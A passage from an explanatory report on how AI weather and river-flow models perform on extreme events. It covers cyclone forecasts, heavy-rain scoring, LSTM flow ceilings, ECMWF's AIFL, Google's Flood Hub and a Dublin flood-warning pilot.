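DeepMind's track error three days ahead was 18% smaller than the official forecast's and about half that of GFS. Its advantage over the official forecast disappeared by day five, although that comparison includes only 59 forecasts. In the eastern Pacific, however, its average error at five days was 162 km, compared with 207 km for the official forecast and 252 km for ECMWF's physics-based model.

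The wind errors show that physics-based models can also make storms too weak. ECMWF's physics-based model barely beat the simple baseline in the Atlantic and did worse than the baseline in the eastern Pacific. HAFS-A, a regional model built for hurricanes, did much better. In the eastern Pacific it had the smallest five-day wind error in the comparison, 22 km/h against DeepMind's 31 km/h. A model's resolution and purpose can matter more for forecasting cyclone strength than whether it uses physical equations or a neural network.

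ECMWF's AI model had the opposite strengths and weaknesses to HAFS-A. In 2025 it forecast tracks better than ECMWF's physics-based model but showed no skill on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). DeepMind's model may have avoided this failure because its training included cyclone records, but nobody has published a test that isolates their effect.

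The available figures for 2026 run to 6 September and cover the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific together. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, compiled them for Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). DeepMind's track error was as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days, and its wind error was about the same. The best wind forecasts came from HCCA, a consensus that combines several models and corrects their usual biases. NHC and CIRA have been working to add DeepMind's model to HCCA, so HCCA's lead does not necessarily mean that physics-based models forecast wind better.

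A forecast with a smaller average error can still be harder to act on if it keeps changing, because authorities cannot reverse an evacuation decision every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the most accurate track overall, but its successive forecasts jumped back and forth. The official forecast moved steadily eastward, and Franklin judged that it settled on the right track sooner.

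### A wider test of AI ensembles

In NHC's figures, each forecast is a single track. Chalumeau and colleagues instead tested whole ensembles on cyclones around the world, including only those with one-minute winds of at least 119 km/h. They estimated a map of probability density from the positions of an ensemble's members, then scored the ensemble on the density at the storm's real position. An ensemble scores well if many members are close to the real storm, even when the others follow a different path.

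FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, beat IFS-ENS on 90% of 41 storms from 2025, and GenCast beat IFS-ENS on 78%. An earlier version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, had beaten IFS-ENS on 68% of 106 storms from 2021 to 2023. The two tests used different storms and models, so the increase does not measure progress. The 2025 score uses only ensemble members that contain the storm, and the test includes no cases where a cyclone failed to form, so the results do not measure false alarms for new cyclones.

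FGN also located the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure more accurately than IFS-ENS, but its peak winds, like GenCast's, were too weak. Both models were trained further on ECMWF's operational analyses, which have stronger cyclones than ERA5, yet their storms remained close to ERA5 strength. Once Chalumeau and colleagues allowed for the difference in strength, the relationship between wind and pressure in the models' storms matched that in the operational analyses. The models had apparently learned a realistic storm structure at too low an intensity, which gives some hope that a correction could work.

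Good average track accuracy can also hide poor early forecasts. In *MAUSAM*, a study of the South Asian monsoon, Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025) examined Cyclones Tauktae and Yaas, which struck India in May 2021. Seven days before landfall, GenCast's forecasts showed both storms staying away from the Indian coast. Four days before landfall, GenCast and AIFS both predicted the tracks better than IFS-ENS. The IFS-ENS members were consistently more spread out, so they covered more of the possible paths.

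### Rapid intensification

Forecasters call it rapid intensification when a cyclone's peak wind rises by at least 56 km/h in 24 hours. It leaves the least time to prepare, and the Atlantic had 23 episodes in 2025. Allen and colleagues compared forecasts of these episodes in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, including a version of AIFS with a correction learned from its errors in 2016–2024:

| Forecast | Average wind error, all cases | During rapid intensification | Average shortfall during rapid intensification |
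|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS Single | 65 km/h | 132 km/h | 132 km/h |
| AIFS Single, corrected | 20 km/h | 39 km/h | 36 km/h |
| Google DeepMind | 20 km/h | 44 km/h | 43 km/h |
| Official NHC forecast | 20 km/h | 37 km/h | 36 km/h |

Uncorrected AIFS is useless for this purpose. The differences between the other three are not statistically significant, so they can't be ranked. All of them, including the human forecasters, underestimated the storms, and their errors roughly doubled during rapid intensification.

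NHC also measured how well each forecast caught episodes, using the critical success index, which divides the hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. In Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin's *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, the official forecasts had a higher index and caught more episodes than any model available in real time. DeepMind's result was about the same as that of HWFI, an older regional physics-based model.

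This comparison covers only storms that intensified rapidly at some point. It leaves out false alarms for storms that never did, so the forecaster's dilemma partly applies here too. In 2025, for example, NHC's intensity errors were large for Jerry, which did not strengthen as predicted.

### Hurricanes Helene and Melissa

Messori and colleagues cite a study in which three AI models matched GFS on the track of Hurricane Helene, which struck Florida in September 2024, but made the storm too weak in both its low-level winds and its central pressure. GFS did not have this bias. Human forecasters' official Atlantic track forecasts set accuracy records at every lead time that year (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025, *Forecast Verification Report*). An AI model that only matched GFS on track would have added little to the Helene forecast, and a warning based on its winds would have understated the danger.

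Hurricane Melissa reached Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with sustained winds of 296 km/h, which tied the record for an Atlantic landfall. Its winds had peaked earlier at 306 km/h, equalling the Atlantic record set by Hurricane Allen in 1980. The Watchers reports 95 deaths across the region, 45 of them in Jamaica.

Both of ECMWF's ensembles underpredicted Hurricane Melissa's strength. In *Hurricane Melissa*, Magnusson and Prates found that some IFS members predicted the rapid intensification, but none reached the observed pressure, which was below 900 hPa. The AIFS ensemble missed the intensification entirely. Because the AIFS forecast was an ensemble, blurring from squared-error training cannot fully explain the miss.

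After Melissa intensified, both of ECMWF's models also started their forecasts from a storm much weaker than the real one. The central pressure in the ECMWF analyses they started from was about 60 hPa too high, even though aircraft had measured the storm closely.

NHC did far better. Five days before landfall, when Melissa was still a tropical storm with winds of 74 km/h, it forecast a Category 4 hurricane over western Jamaica. It gave nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. Reinhart, in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, reports that DeepMind's model had the most accurate track forecasts of any model, and that the official wind forecasts were more accurate than those of every model up to four days ahead.

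Google DeepMind (2026) says its model helped NHC predict the intensification. Cangialosi and colleagues credit improved regional hurricane models as well as AI ensembles, which together made forecasters confident enough to predict a stronger storm. This is good evidence for using an AI model alongside other guidance, but not for issuing its wind forecast unchanged.

Melissa was also not a clear test beyond the training data. Hurricane Allen had equalled its peak wind, and Gilbert in 1988 and Wilma in 2005 had lower central pressures. All three fall within the period since 1979 that AI models usually learn from. A cyclone stronger than any in that period would be a harder test. No published comparison of AI ensembles yet covers such a cyclone.

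### Why heavy rain is difficult to score

Rain varies over much shorter distances than temperature, so a small error in position can ruin an otherwise good forecast. Suppose 100 mm falls in one grid box and none in the box next to it. Three forecasts would receive these scores:

| Forecast for the two boxes | Total squared error | Result for a warning at 80 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm and 100 mm (right amount, wrong box) | 20,000 | One miss, one false alarm |
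| 0 mm and 0 mm | 10,000 | One miss |
| 50 mm and 50 mm | 5,000 | One miss |

A forecast that puts heavy rain in the wrong grid box is penalised twice, once where it predicted the rain and once where the rain fell. Spreading the rain over both boxes gives the lowest error, but neither box then reaches the warning threshold. If the threshold were 40 mm, both boxes would reach it, producing one hit and one false alarm. A low average error can therefore come with either too few heavy-rain warnings or too many, depending on the threshold.

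The reference data are a second difficulty. ERA5's rainfall estimates for India, for example, use no rainfall measurements from India, so a model can match ERA5 closely and still be wrong about how much rain fell.

### Henan and Bangladesh

In July 2021, rain in Henan, China, broke the country's hourly rainfall record. Messori and colleagues describe a study in which GraphCast and FuXi both captured the conditions behind it, including a strong subtropical high, Typhoon In-Fa and converging moisture. In forecasts started a few days ahead, GraphCast predicted how the rain developed over time better than HRES did, and it also located the rain better. But GraphCast predicted too little rain, even when the forecast began at the onset of the event, and HRES came closer to the total.

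For Henan, GraphCast would have given a useful early alert but a poor estimate of the flood. It also outputs rainfall in six-hour totals, so it could not have forecast the hourly record. The forecast for the 2024 Dubai storm was better, probably because the training data contained similar storms elsewhere with as much rain.

Good average scores can hide poor forecasts of extreme rain. A study cited by Messori and colleagues found that GraphCast's rainfall forecasts for Bangladesh, one to three days ahead, had the highest correlation with observations and the lowest typical error. For extreme rain, however, GraphCast had a lower critical success index than both ECMWF's physics-based model and GFS, and a larger share of its forecasts were false alarms. In the heat tests, single-forecast AI models mostly had the opposite problem, with many misses and few false alarms, so a service cannot assume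 that a model's bias for heat will also apply to rain.

### The South Asian monsoon

Gupta and colleagues compared seven AI models with observations from India and found that the models' temperature and wind errors were 15–45% larger against 458 weather stations than against ERA5. Part of that gap comes from the usual mismatch between a grid cell and a station, but tests against ERA5 still make forecasts look more accurate than they are for users on the ground.

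The rainfall tests covered the three models that forecast rain: GraphCast, AIFS and GenCast. One day ahead, all three followed the national daily total well over the whole season, but they predicted light rain too often and days with more than 50 mm too rarely. GraphCast underestimated the heaviest rain most, while AIFS came closest to both ERA5 and the rain gauges. All three failed to predict an extreme downpour in Kerala at the end of July.

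The models' mix of light and heavy rain closely resembled ERA5's, so part of the shortfall probably comes from their training data. Some of the disagreement may instead come from the gauges, which can lose rain to wind and splashing. The AI models forecast too little heavy rain, but Gupta and colleagues did not run the same test on a physics-based model, so their results don't show whether one would have done better.

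### Rainfall in Africa

Cheap AI forecasts could help African weather services that cannot afford to run a detailed physics-based model. Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026) tested GraphCast, GenCast and FGN against IFS-ENS in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*. They converted every model's output into probabilities with the method behind the potential CRPS, then scored those probabilities on years they had not used to fit the conversion.

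The AI models improved on IFS-ENS, the physics-based model, by a median of about 5%. This median covers only places where the difference was statistically significant, so the typical gain across the continent is probably smaller. The AI models were better in wet regions, while IFS-ENS was better on dry, high ground, where its finer grid represents mountains more accurately. Around Cameroon and Gabon, the AI models' gain from June to September exceeded 15% one day ahead but fell to 2–5% at longer lead times.

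Africa has few rain gauges, and their number is falling. Nath and colleagues therefore used three datasets that combine satellite images with gauge readings, and the verdict depended on which one they chose. Over the continent as a whole, the results were:

| Reference data | Result |
|---|---|
| IMERG | AI models clearly better than IFS-ENS |
| RFEv2 | No significant difference |
| CHIRPS | Every model except GraphCast worse than a forecast based on past climate |

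GraphCast's success when scored against CHIRPS may be an artefact, because CHIRPS records zero rain wherever the long-term average is zero, which favours models that forecast no rain at all there. When Nath and colleagues looked only at places and months with regular rain, the AI models beat IFS-ENS on all three datasets, which is better evidence than the result from any one dataset.

The scores include every rainfall amount, so they don't measure skill on extreme rain. The conversion still gives zero probability to any amount above the highest in the same climate zone.

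### Few tests of rainfall ensembles beyond the record

The October 2026 studies whose results favoured AI ensembles on record-breaking weather did not include rainfall. Most rainfall tests use single forecasts rather than ensembles. Messori and colleagues conclude that there are few independent evaluations of AI ensembles on record-breaking events.

In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) tested 50-member ensembles of FuXi, GraphCast and SFNO on the August 2022 floods in Pakistan and on extremes worldwide. They built the ensembles by slightly altering the starting conditions. The ensembles predicted extreme temperatures better than extreme rain, and they performed worse than both IFS-ENS and the AIFS ensemble. The choice of model mattered more than the method of altering the starting conditions.

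That result supports using models designed to produce ensembles over improvising ensembles from single-forecast models. Readers can infer little from it about local downpours, because the researchers scored every forecast against ERA5 on a grid with boxes about 110 km wide at the equator, which is too coarse to show much of a storm that floods one valley.

Finer grids seem to help AI models forecast extreme rainfall. In a study of atmospheric rivers that Messori and colleagues cite, a regional AI model with a 6 km grid captured extreme rainfall better than both the IFS and the 31 km global AI model it came from, and performed about as well as a regional physics-based model. Another AI system, with a 1 km grid over China, beat HRES, but every model in that comparison still underestimated the most intense rain.

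### Short-range forecasts for flash floods

Flash floods can follow intense rain within an hour or two, so six-hour rainfall totals are a poor basis for a warning. A forecast of 60 mm in six hours could mean 10 mm every hour or a single burst of 60 mm, and the burst is far more likely to overwhelm drains and small streams. Gupta and colleagues found that six-hour forecasts did not show such bursts in Kochi, in southern India.

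Nowcasting uses the latest observations, usually radar images, to predict how rain will move and change over the next few hours. An extreme storm is often already visible when the nowcast is made, so the system doesn't have to predict days ahead that it will form. However, a nowcast gives much less warning. There is time to close roads or move people to higher ground, but not to carry out a planned evacuation of a large area.

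There is little comparative evidence on AI nowcasts of extreme rain. Messori and colleagues describe a study from Taiwan in which an AI nowcasting model outperformed a rapidly updated physics-based model on several cases of heavy rain. A few cases from one island cannot show how often the model raises false alarms, or whether its forecasts can maintain rain rates higher than any in its training data.

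Where radar coverage is poor, satellites are the main alternative, but they estimate rain indirectly and often too late for flash flood warnings. The fastest version of IMERG arrives about four hours after the observations, when a flash flood may already be over. The version that Nath and colleagues used to check forecasts takes three and a half months because it needs monthly gauge data. IMERG is also less accurate in complex terrain and along coasts, according to its documentation. A service in a mountainous region without radar or a dense gauge network may therefore be unable to tell, even afterwards, whether it missed a flash flood because the rainfall forecast was wrong.

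## AI river-flow models and flood warnings

Snowmelt, or weeks of ordinary rain on ground that is already wet, can cause a record flood without record rain. *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks* (Baste, Klotz and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which only 18–44% of extreme annual floods coincided with the heaviest rain. A flood warning therefore needs a model of the catchment, the land that drains to a given point on the river, as well as a weather forecast.

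Once trained, many AI river models also have a maximum flow they can output, however much rain falls. No one has shown that AI weather models have a similar limit.

### From rainfall to a flood alert

Most AI flood systems use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. ECMWF's global river model, AIFL, is typical. *AIFL* (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, 2026) describes five daily weather inputs, each averaged over the catchment: rainfall, temperature, air pressure and two measures of radiation. The network receives 170 days of these values up to the present and ten days of forecasts, along with 203 fixed facts about the catchment, such as its slope, soil and land cover.

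AIFL outputs ten daily flows, each expressed as a depth of water spread over the whole catchment. To convert a depth $q$ in millimetres per day into a flow $Q$ in cubic metres per second, the operator multiplies by the catchment's area $A$ in square kilometres:

$$Q=\frac{qA}{86.4}$$

For a catchment of 182 km², 27 mm per day is about 57 m³/s.

The service then compares the forecast with a return-period flow. The 20-year flow is the level that a river has a 5% chance of exceeding in any one year. To estimate it, hydrologists take the highest flow of each year and fit a statistical distribution to those values. Taccari and colleagues use the Gumbel distribution, which gives the $T$-year flow as

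$$x_T=m-s\,\ln\!\left[-\ln\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{T}\right)\right]$$

where $m$ sets the distribution's position and $s$ its spread. With $m$ = 100 m³/s and $s$ = 25 m³/s, the 5-year, 20-year and 50-year flows are 137, 174 and 198 m³/s. A forecast of 180 m³/s would then trigger a 20-year alert but not a 50-year one.

The yearly maxima can come from a river gauge or from a long simulation by the model itself. AIFL's alerts use its own simulation for 1980–2024. This method also works on rivers without a gauge. If a model always predicts 70% of the real flow, the thresholds from its simulation will also be 70% of the real ones, so the alert still comes at the right time. However, an engineer cannot use the biased forecast to work out how high the water will rise unless someone corrects it first.

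### Why an LSTM has a ceiling

An LSTM stores its memory in a set of numbers called cell states, which can play a role similar to the snow, soil moisture and groundwater in a catchment. At each step $t$, it updates every cell state $c$ and calculates a hidden value $h$:

$$c_t=f_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,g_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\tanh(c_t)$$

Here $g_t$ is the candidate for new information, based on the day's weather and the previous hidden values. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much old memory remains, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much new information enters, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the result is passed on.

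The function tanh always gives a value between −1 and 1, and multiplying by $o_t$ cannot enlarge it. Every hidden value therefore lies between −1 and 1. In the usual design, the predicted flow is a weighted sum of the hidden values plus a constant $b$, called the bias:

$$q_t=b+\sum_k w_k h_{k,t}\;<\;b+\sum_k |w_k|$$

The right-hand side is the ceiling. It depends only on the weights and the bias, which training has already fixed.

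A network with three hidden values, weights of 30, −20 and 10, and a bias of 2 mm per day cannot predict more than 2 + 30 + 20 + 10 = 62 mm per day. On a wet day with hidden values of 0.9, −0.8 and 0.7, it predicts 2 + 27 + 16 + 7 = 52 mm per day. A storm ten times as heavy could raise that prediction by no more than 10 mm per day. The output also flattens well before the ceiling, because doubling a cell state from 2 to 4 raises its tanh only from 0.964 to 0.999.

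The highest flow a model can predict, its ceiling, depends heavily on the training data. *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin* (Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues, 2024) compared one LSTM trained on 531 American catchments with 531 LSTMs trained on one catchment each. In the test decade, only 10 observed flows across all the catchments exceeded the shared model's ceiling, compared with more than 6,000 for the single-catchment models. Training on wetter rivers increases the model's weights, which raises the ceiling further above a dry river's own record.

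The ceiling is a depth of water per day, so it matters most in small, wet catchments, where a storm can cover the whole area at once. Large rivers seldom get near it. Anyone with the trained weights can calculate the ceiling in seconds, and a warning service should compare it with the largest floods on record before adopting such a model.

### Tests with rain beyond the record

Baste and colleagues trained LSTMs on 196 Swiss catchments and then tested them with rain heavier than any in the training data. For 201 very wet days in 25 catchments, they replaced the real rainfall with the amounts expected once in 50, 100 and 300 years.

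The five LSTMs had an average output ceiling of 73 mm per day. The training data included 66 days with higher flows, among them a flood of 183 mm per day in August 2005, so the models could not reproduce these floods even though they had been trained on them 20 times. In practice, the highest output was only 60 mm per day, and 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days did not raise it.

Larger networks and more data helped, but only partly:

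| LSTM | Highest flow in training data | Ceiling | Highest output in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 hidden values, Swiss data | 183 mm/day | 73 mm/day | 60 mm/day |
| 256 hidden values, Swiss data | 183 mm/day | 120 mm/day | 75 mm/day |
| 256 hidden values, Swiss and US data | 299 mm/day | 194 mm/day | 110 mm/day |

The comparison model was a hybrid in which an LSTM sets the parameters of HBV, a simple conventional model that passes water through a series of storage tanks. The tanks have no upper limit and cannot lose water, so there is no ceiling on the flow the hybrid can predict. In the three events with the most runoff, rainfall increased by 39% between the 50-year and 300-year storms, while peak flow rose by 51% in the hybrid and 6% in the LSTM. Hydrologists would expect the share of rain that runs off to grow in a bigger storm, because more of the ground is saturated, but in the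 LSTM it shrank.

Full memory cells only partly explain the flattening. In one-day storms, at most about 50–75% of the cells were close to their limit, and heavier rain hardly changed that share. The input gate kept most of the extra rain out of the memory, or the forget gate discarded what was already there. The gap between the LSTM and the hybrid was much smaller for storms lasting three or five days, so the flattening is worst for short, intense rain.

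Nobody knows the true flow for these invented storms, and Baste and colleagues changed the rainfall without changing the temperature or sunshine to match. The tests show an implausible response but don't measure how large the error would be in a real flood. The failure to reproduce real floods from the training data is more serious, and it does not depend on invented rain. The hybrid's highest output, 144 mm per day, was also below the 183 mm record. On the same 201 days with their real rainfall, the LSTM's typical error was slightly smaller than the hybrid's.

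### Tests with real floods withheld

An earlier study, *Deep learning rainfall-runoff predictions of extreme events* (Frame and colleagues, 2022), was more favourable. It reported that an LSTM stayed relatively accurate on extreme floods even when its training data contained none. The study compared the LSTM with two conventional models, the Sacramento Model and the US National Water Model. Forcing the LSTM to conserve the total amount of water made its forecasts of extremes worse. Baste and colleagues summarise the same results more cautiously, saying that on the most extreme events the LSTM beat one of the two conventional models and was slightly worse than the other.

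In *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation to extreme events*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and added a hybrid model. They used 531 American catchments, training only on years in which the river stayed below its 5-year flow and testing on the years in which it went higher. They trained the LSTM and the hybrid on all the catchments together but fitted HBV to each catchment separately, which suits conventional models better.

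For floods between the 5-year and 25-year levels, the LSTM was slightly more accurate than the hybrid and HBV. Above the 25-year level, any difference between the LSTM and the hybrid was smaller than the variation from retraining the same model with different random starting weights. For floods rarer than one in 50 years, typical errors were close to 60% for all three models, including HBV, which has no upper limit on the flow it can predict.

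The ceiling did matter in some places. The LSTM's highest prediction was 78.9 mm per day, just under its ceiling of 83.9. The hybrid predicted the rarest floods better than the LSTM in a group of very wet catchments in the Pacific Northwest. In seven of the ten catchments there with the largest errors, the real floods exceeded the LSTM's ceiling, so it could not have forecast them correctly with any rainfall input.

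The LSTM did better in the dry centre of the country. Intense rain there can run straight off the surface, but HBV sends all water through its storage tanks, which delays and flattens the peak. A model that conserves water can also be less accurate when the rainfall data are wrong. In two Oregon floods, more water flowed down the river than the data showed as rain. The extra water may have been snowmelt that HBV failed to simulate, or rain missing from the data. If the recorded rainfall was too low, a model that conserves water could not have matched the flood, but an LSTM can learn to compensate if the data are always too low in the same place.

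The geographical pattern may explain why the studies' results differ. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues removed floods from the training data if they were large for their own river, but a moderate flow in a wet catchment can exceed a record flood in a dry one. The LSTM's training data therefore still contained large flows from other rivers, much as GraphCast's training data contained heavier storms than the one in Dubai. For the wettest catchments, there were no such examples. An LSTM trained on many rivers can predict flows above a river's own record, but it is a poor choice for estimating the peak of a flood that would be among the largest in its entire training data.

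The flattening also makes graded alerts less informative. If the model's output rises by only 6% between a 50-year and a 300-year storm, it may still cross the highest alert threshold in time, but the warning service will have little basis for telling residents that this flood will be far worse than the last one.

### Training on past weather and running on forecasts

River models usually learn from reanalysis but run on weather forecasts, which have different biases. Taccari and colleagues measured this distribution shift by comparing daily rainfall in ERA5-Land, the land version of ERA5, with one-day forecasts from the IFS. In the typical catchment, the two distributions differed by 4.5% of average wet-day rainfall. In a tenth of catchments the difference was more than 12%, and it was often largest in Africa and South America.

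AIFL was trained in two stages. In the first, the network learned how catchments respond to rain from 40 years of ERA5-Land data and river measurements at 18,588 stations. In the second, all its weights were trained further on IFS forecasts for 2016–2019, at the 2,010 stations with suitable records, to adjust it to the forecasts it would receive in use. On the Hokitika River in New Zealand, where the IFS forecasts too much rain at the peaks, AIFL persistently overestimated the river's flow after the first stage. The second stage corrected most of this error.

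Taccari and colleagues scored the results with a modified Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE′), which combines correlation, average bias and variability. A perfect forecast scores 1. The two-stage model had a median score of 0.663, compared with 0.645 for a model trained only on IFS forecasts and 0.604 for one trained on a random mixture of both sources.

The second stage mainly improved the worst cases. It raised the average score across 2,003 test stations from 0.21 to 0.44, but the typical station's score fell slightly. Scores dropped by more than 0.1 at 23% of stations and rose by more than 0.1 at 18%, though the gains were far larger than the losses. A national service would need to check whether the second stage helps on its own rivers, and repeat the check after each IFS upgrade.

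These scores are based on rainfall forecasts made one day ahead. With rainfall forecasts made ten days ahead, the median score fell to 0.215, mostly because the forecasts had the rain arriving at the wrong time. After day five, the typical flow forecast was worse than predicting the river's average flow.

### How many floods AIFL catches

Taccari and colleagues also counted the floods AIFL caught and missed between January 2021 and September 2024, again with rainfall forecast one day ahead. AIFL issues an alert when its forecast exceeds a threshold. They tested two thresholds, one calculated from AIFL's own long simulation and the other from river measurements. In both tests, a flood counted as real if the measured flow exceeded the threshold from river measurements.

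| Return period | Floods caught, AIFL's own thresholds | Alerts that were false | Floods caught, measured thresholds | Alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 39% | 15% | 50% | 58% |
| 2 years | 31% | 16% | 46% | 59% |
| 5 years | 14% | 14% | 35% | 63% |
| 10 years | 0% | 0% | 25% | 71% |
| 20 years | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| 50 years | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With its own thresholds, AIFL missed 86% of 5-year floods. ECMWF's *AIFL* (2026), a web article about the model, reports "zero false alarms across all return periods up to 50 years", but in the paper's table, about one in seven alerts was false for floods with return periods of up to five years. For rarer floods, the zero means little because a system that never issues an alert also has no false alarms. The paper's conclusion also states that AIFL identified one-third of 50-year floods, but its table shows that the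 model identified none.

At the 20-year level with measured thresholds, 12% of alerts were correct, yet the share of floods caught is zero. These figures cannot come from one set of counts, so they probably summarize separate results for each station. If so, a zero in these results describes the typical station, and AIFL may have caught such floods at others. Most stations would not have had a 20-year flood in under four years.

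The test was also strict in requiring the forecast to exceed the threshold on the same day as the river. An alert one day early counted as both a miss and a false alarm, though many emergency managers would have found it useful. Even so, the published figures do not show that AIFL can reliably detect floods beyond the 10-year level.

Taccari and colleagues attribute AIFL's underestimated peaks to training on squared error, which has the same effect on single-forecast weather models. AIFL's simulated 10-year and 20-year flows average about 90% of the measured ones. But they attribute the many false alarms under thresholds based on measured flows to AIFL predicting too much water in extremes. The two explanations are hard to reconcile unless the model's bias differs greatly between rivers.

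How rare a flood appears can depend heavily on the thresholds used, as it did when Storm Henk flooded parts of Belgium in January 2024. At Straimont, where the river drains 182 km², AIFL forecast a clear flood six days before the peak. Early forecasts gave about 50 m³/s, and the river reached 56.5 m³/s. The forecast from a day earlier had missed the flood because the IFS initially predicted little rain. By measured thresholds this was about a 5-year flood, but AIFL's own thresholds for the station are so low that the same flood has a return period of 20 years or more. ECMWF's web article calls it a 1-in-20-year event.

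AIFL then forecast about 70 m³/s for the following day, but by then the river had fallen to 53 m³/s. By AIFL's own thresholds, that was a false alarm for a 20-year flood. The early notice was valuable, but a service that passed on the model's return period would have greatly overstated how rare the flood was.

### Google's Flood Hub

Google publishes river forecasts on a public website called Flood Hub. In the research behind it, *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (*Nature*, 2024), Nearing and colleagues found that an LSTM neural network's forecasts for rivers without gauges were about as reliable five days ahead as same-day estimates from GloFAS, the conventional global system. Their model was at least as accurate on 5-year floods as GloFAS was on 1-year floods.

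This result was important for countries with few river gauges, but it compared the model with GloFAS, which also performs poorly on rivers with few gauges. Matching GloFAS does not show that the model's alerts are reliable enough to act on.

Taccari and colleagues, from a different organisation, later checked Google's model against AIFL, using Google's archived output for 2021–2024 at 1,218 stations. The median KGE′ was 0.678 for Google's model and 0.636 for AIFL. Google's model performed better at 57% of the stations and had fewer complete failures, but AIFL performed better at 55% of stations in catchments under 1,000 km².

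Two features probably helped Google's model. It combines rainfall data from four sources, including rain gauges and satellites, so an error in one source affects the forecast less. It also predicts a range of possible flows with probabilities, whereas AIFL predicts a single value. A competitor ran the comparison, so a result that favours Google is more credible. The comparison scores river flow over all days and does not count floods caught or missed, so it does not test Flood Hub's alerts.

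### Rivers without gauges, dams and flash floods

An AI river model can produce a forecast for a river that no one measures, because it has learned how slope, soil and climate affect runoff elsewhere. Nobody can check that forecast directly, so researchers leave some gauged rivers out of training and test the model on them. AIFL's published scores are all for stations that were also in its training data, so they are weak evidence of how well it works on ungauged rivers. Gauges are also unevenly spread. AIFL's scores were lowest in Africa, where many of the test rivers are dry for long periods.

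Dams cause a different problem because the flow below them depends on when the operator opens the gates, which a model cannot predict from rainfall alone. AIFL receives a fixed number for how heavily people regulate each river, so it can learn that a dam usually flattens floods. But that number stays the same when the reservoir is already full and the operator will have to release water tonight. Taccari and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the weather over a whole catchment also leaves out where lakes and dams lie along the river. A dam is most likely to stop behaving as it did in the training data during an unprecedented flood. A warning service for places below a large dam therefore needs the operator's release plans as well as the model.

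Flash floods are too fast for a model with daily steps. If a stream runs at 200 m³/s for three hours and at 20 m³/s for the other 21, its daily average is 42.5 m³/s, which might not cross any alert threshold. AIFL's good results in smaller catchments are for daily flow, so they do not show that it can warn of such a flood. The predictions of Baste and colleagues' LSTMs also flattened most for short storms. A flash-flood service would need hourly data and a model tested on hourly peaks.

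### Short records and Dublin's warning system

In November 2026, Dublin City Council and EMR, an infrastructure company, announced a pilot of an AI flood warning system. According to South East Radio's *AI Flood Prediction Project Could Be Rolled Out Nationwide*, the system uses ten years of past data and analyses river levels, rainfall and forecasts from Met Éireann, the Irish weather service. Warnings would go to council staff and homeowners. Costa (2026), in *New AI early warning system for major floods to pilot in Dublin City*, reports that the warnings could come 13 to 21 hours ahead.

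Ten years is a short time in which to learn about rare floods. If years are independent, the chance that a record of $n$ years contains at least one $T$-year flood is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{T}\right)^{n}$$

A ten-year record has a 40% chance of including a flood at or above the 20-year level, an 18% chance for the 50-year level and a 10% chance for the 100-year level. The data for any one Dublin river therefore probably contain no flood as large as the 20-year level. The short record also affects the thresholds, because a 50-year flow estimated from ten yearly maxima depends mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution.

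The standard remedy is to train on hundreds of rivers, then adjust the model to the local one. Kratzert and colleagues found that LSTMs trained this way were more accurate than single-river LSTMs, even on rivers with long records, while conventional models did better when fitted to a single river. Yet 122 of the 150 LSTM studies they surveyed had used single catchments. The Irish Times' *‘The most valuable thing we can give people is time’* (2026) describes the Dublin system as developed from a decade of city council data. If the system uses an LSTM and has no other data, it would have the low ceiling that Kratzert and colleagues measured.

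Some local authorities are more hesitant. In March 2026, a councillor in neighbouring South Dublin proposed an AI-assisted local flood warning system. South Dublin County Council replied that predicting localised floods is a considerable challenge, partly because catchments vary so much in size (*Motion No. 3*, 2026).

The environment minister, Darragh O'Brien, has called the Dublin project promising. South East Radio reports that it could go nationwide, but gives no figures for floods caught, missed or falsely predicted. The developers could test the system on Storm Chandra, which caused severe flooding in parts of Dublin in January 2026. They could train it on data from before the storm, run it on the weather forecasts available at the time, and publish when it would have issued a warning and for which streets. They could then do the same for wet days without floods. Small urban streams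 respond to rain within hours, so a warning 21 hours ahead would depend mainly on the rainfall forecast, and a test that used the rain that actually fell would overstate the system's accuracy.

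## Checking whether forecast probabilities hold for extremes

A service that issues an alert whenever the chance of record heat reaches 30% needs that probability to be accurate. If records follow 60% of such forecasts, the service is underestimating the danger and will also miss days when the true chance was above its threshold. In 2022, AI ensembles' probabilities for ordinary new heat records were close to the observed frequency. The evidence is weaker for records broken by a wide margin, and for cyclone winds it points to overconfidence.

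### Why a better score is not enough

The forecaster with the best proper score can still give wrong probabilities. Suppose 10 of 100 days bring record weather. One forecaster gives a 10% chance every day. Another gives 50% on ten days, nine of which bring a record, and 0% on the other 90, one of which also does. The first forecaster's probabilities are perfectly calibrated but don't help in choosing which days need a warning. The second forecaster is more useful because its forecasts pick out the dangerous days, and its Brier score is much better, at 0.035 compared with 0.09. But its 50% should have been 90%, and a service with an alert threshold of 60% would never have issued a warning.

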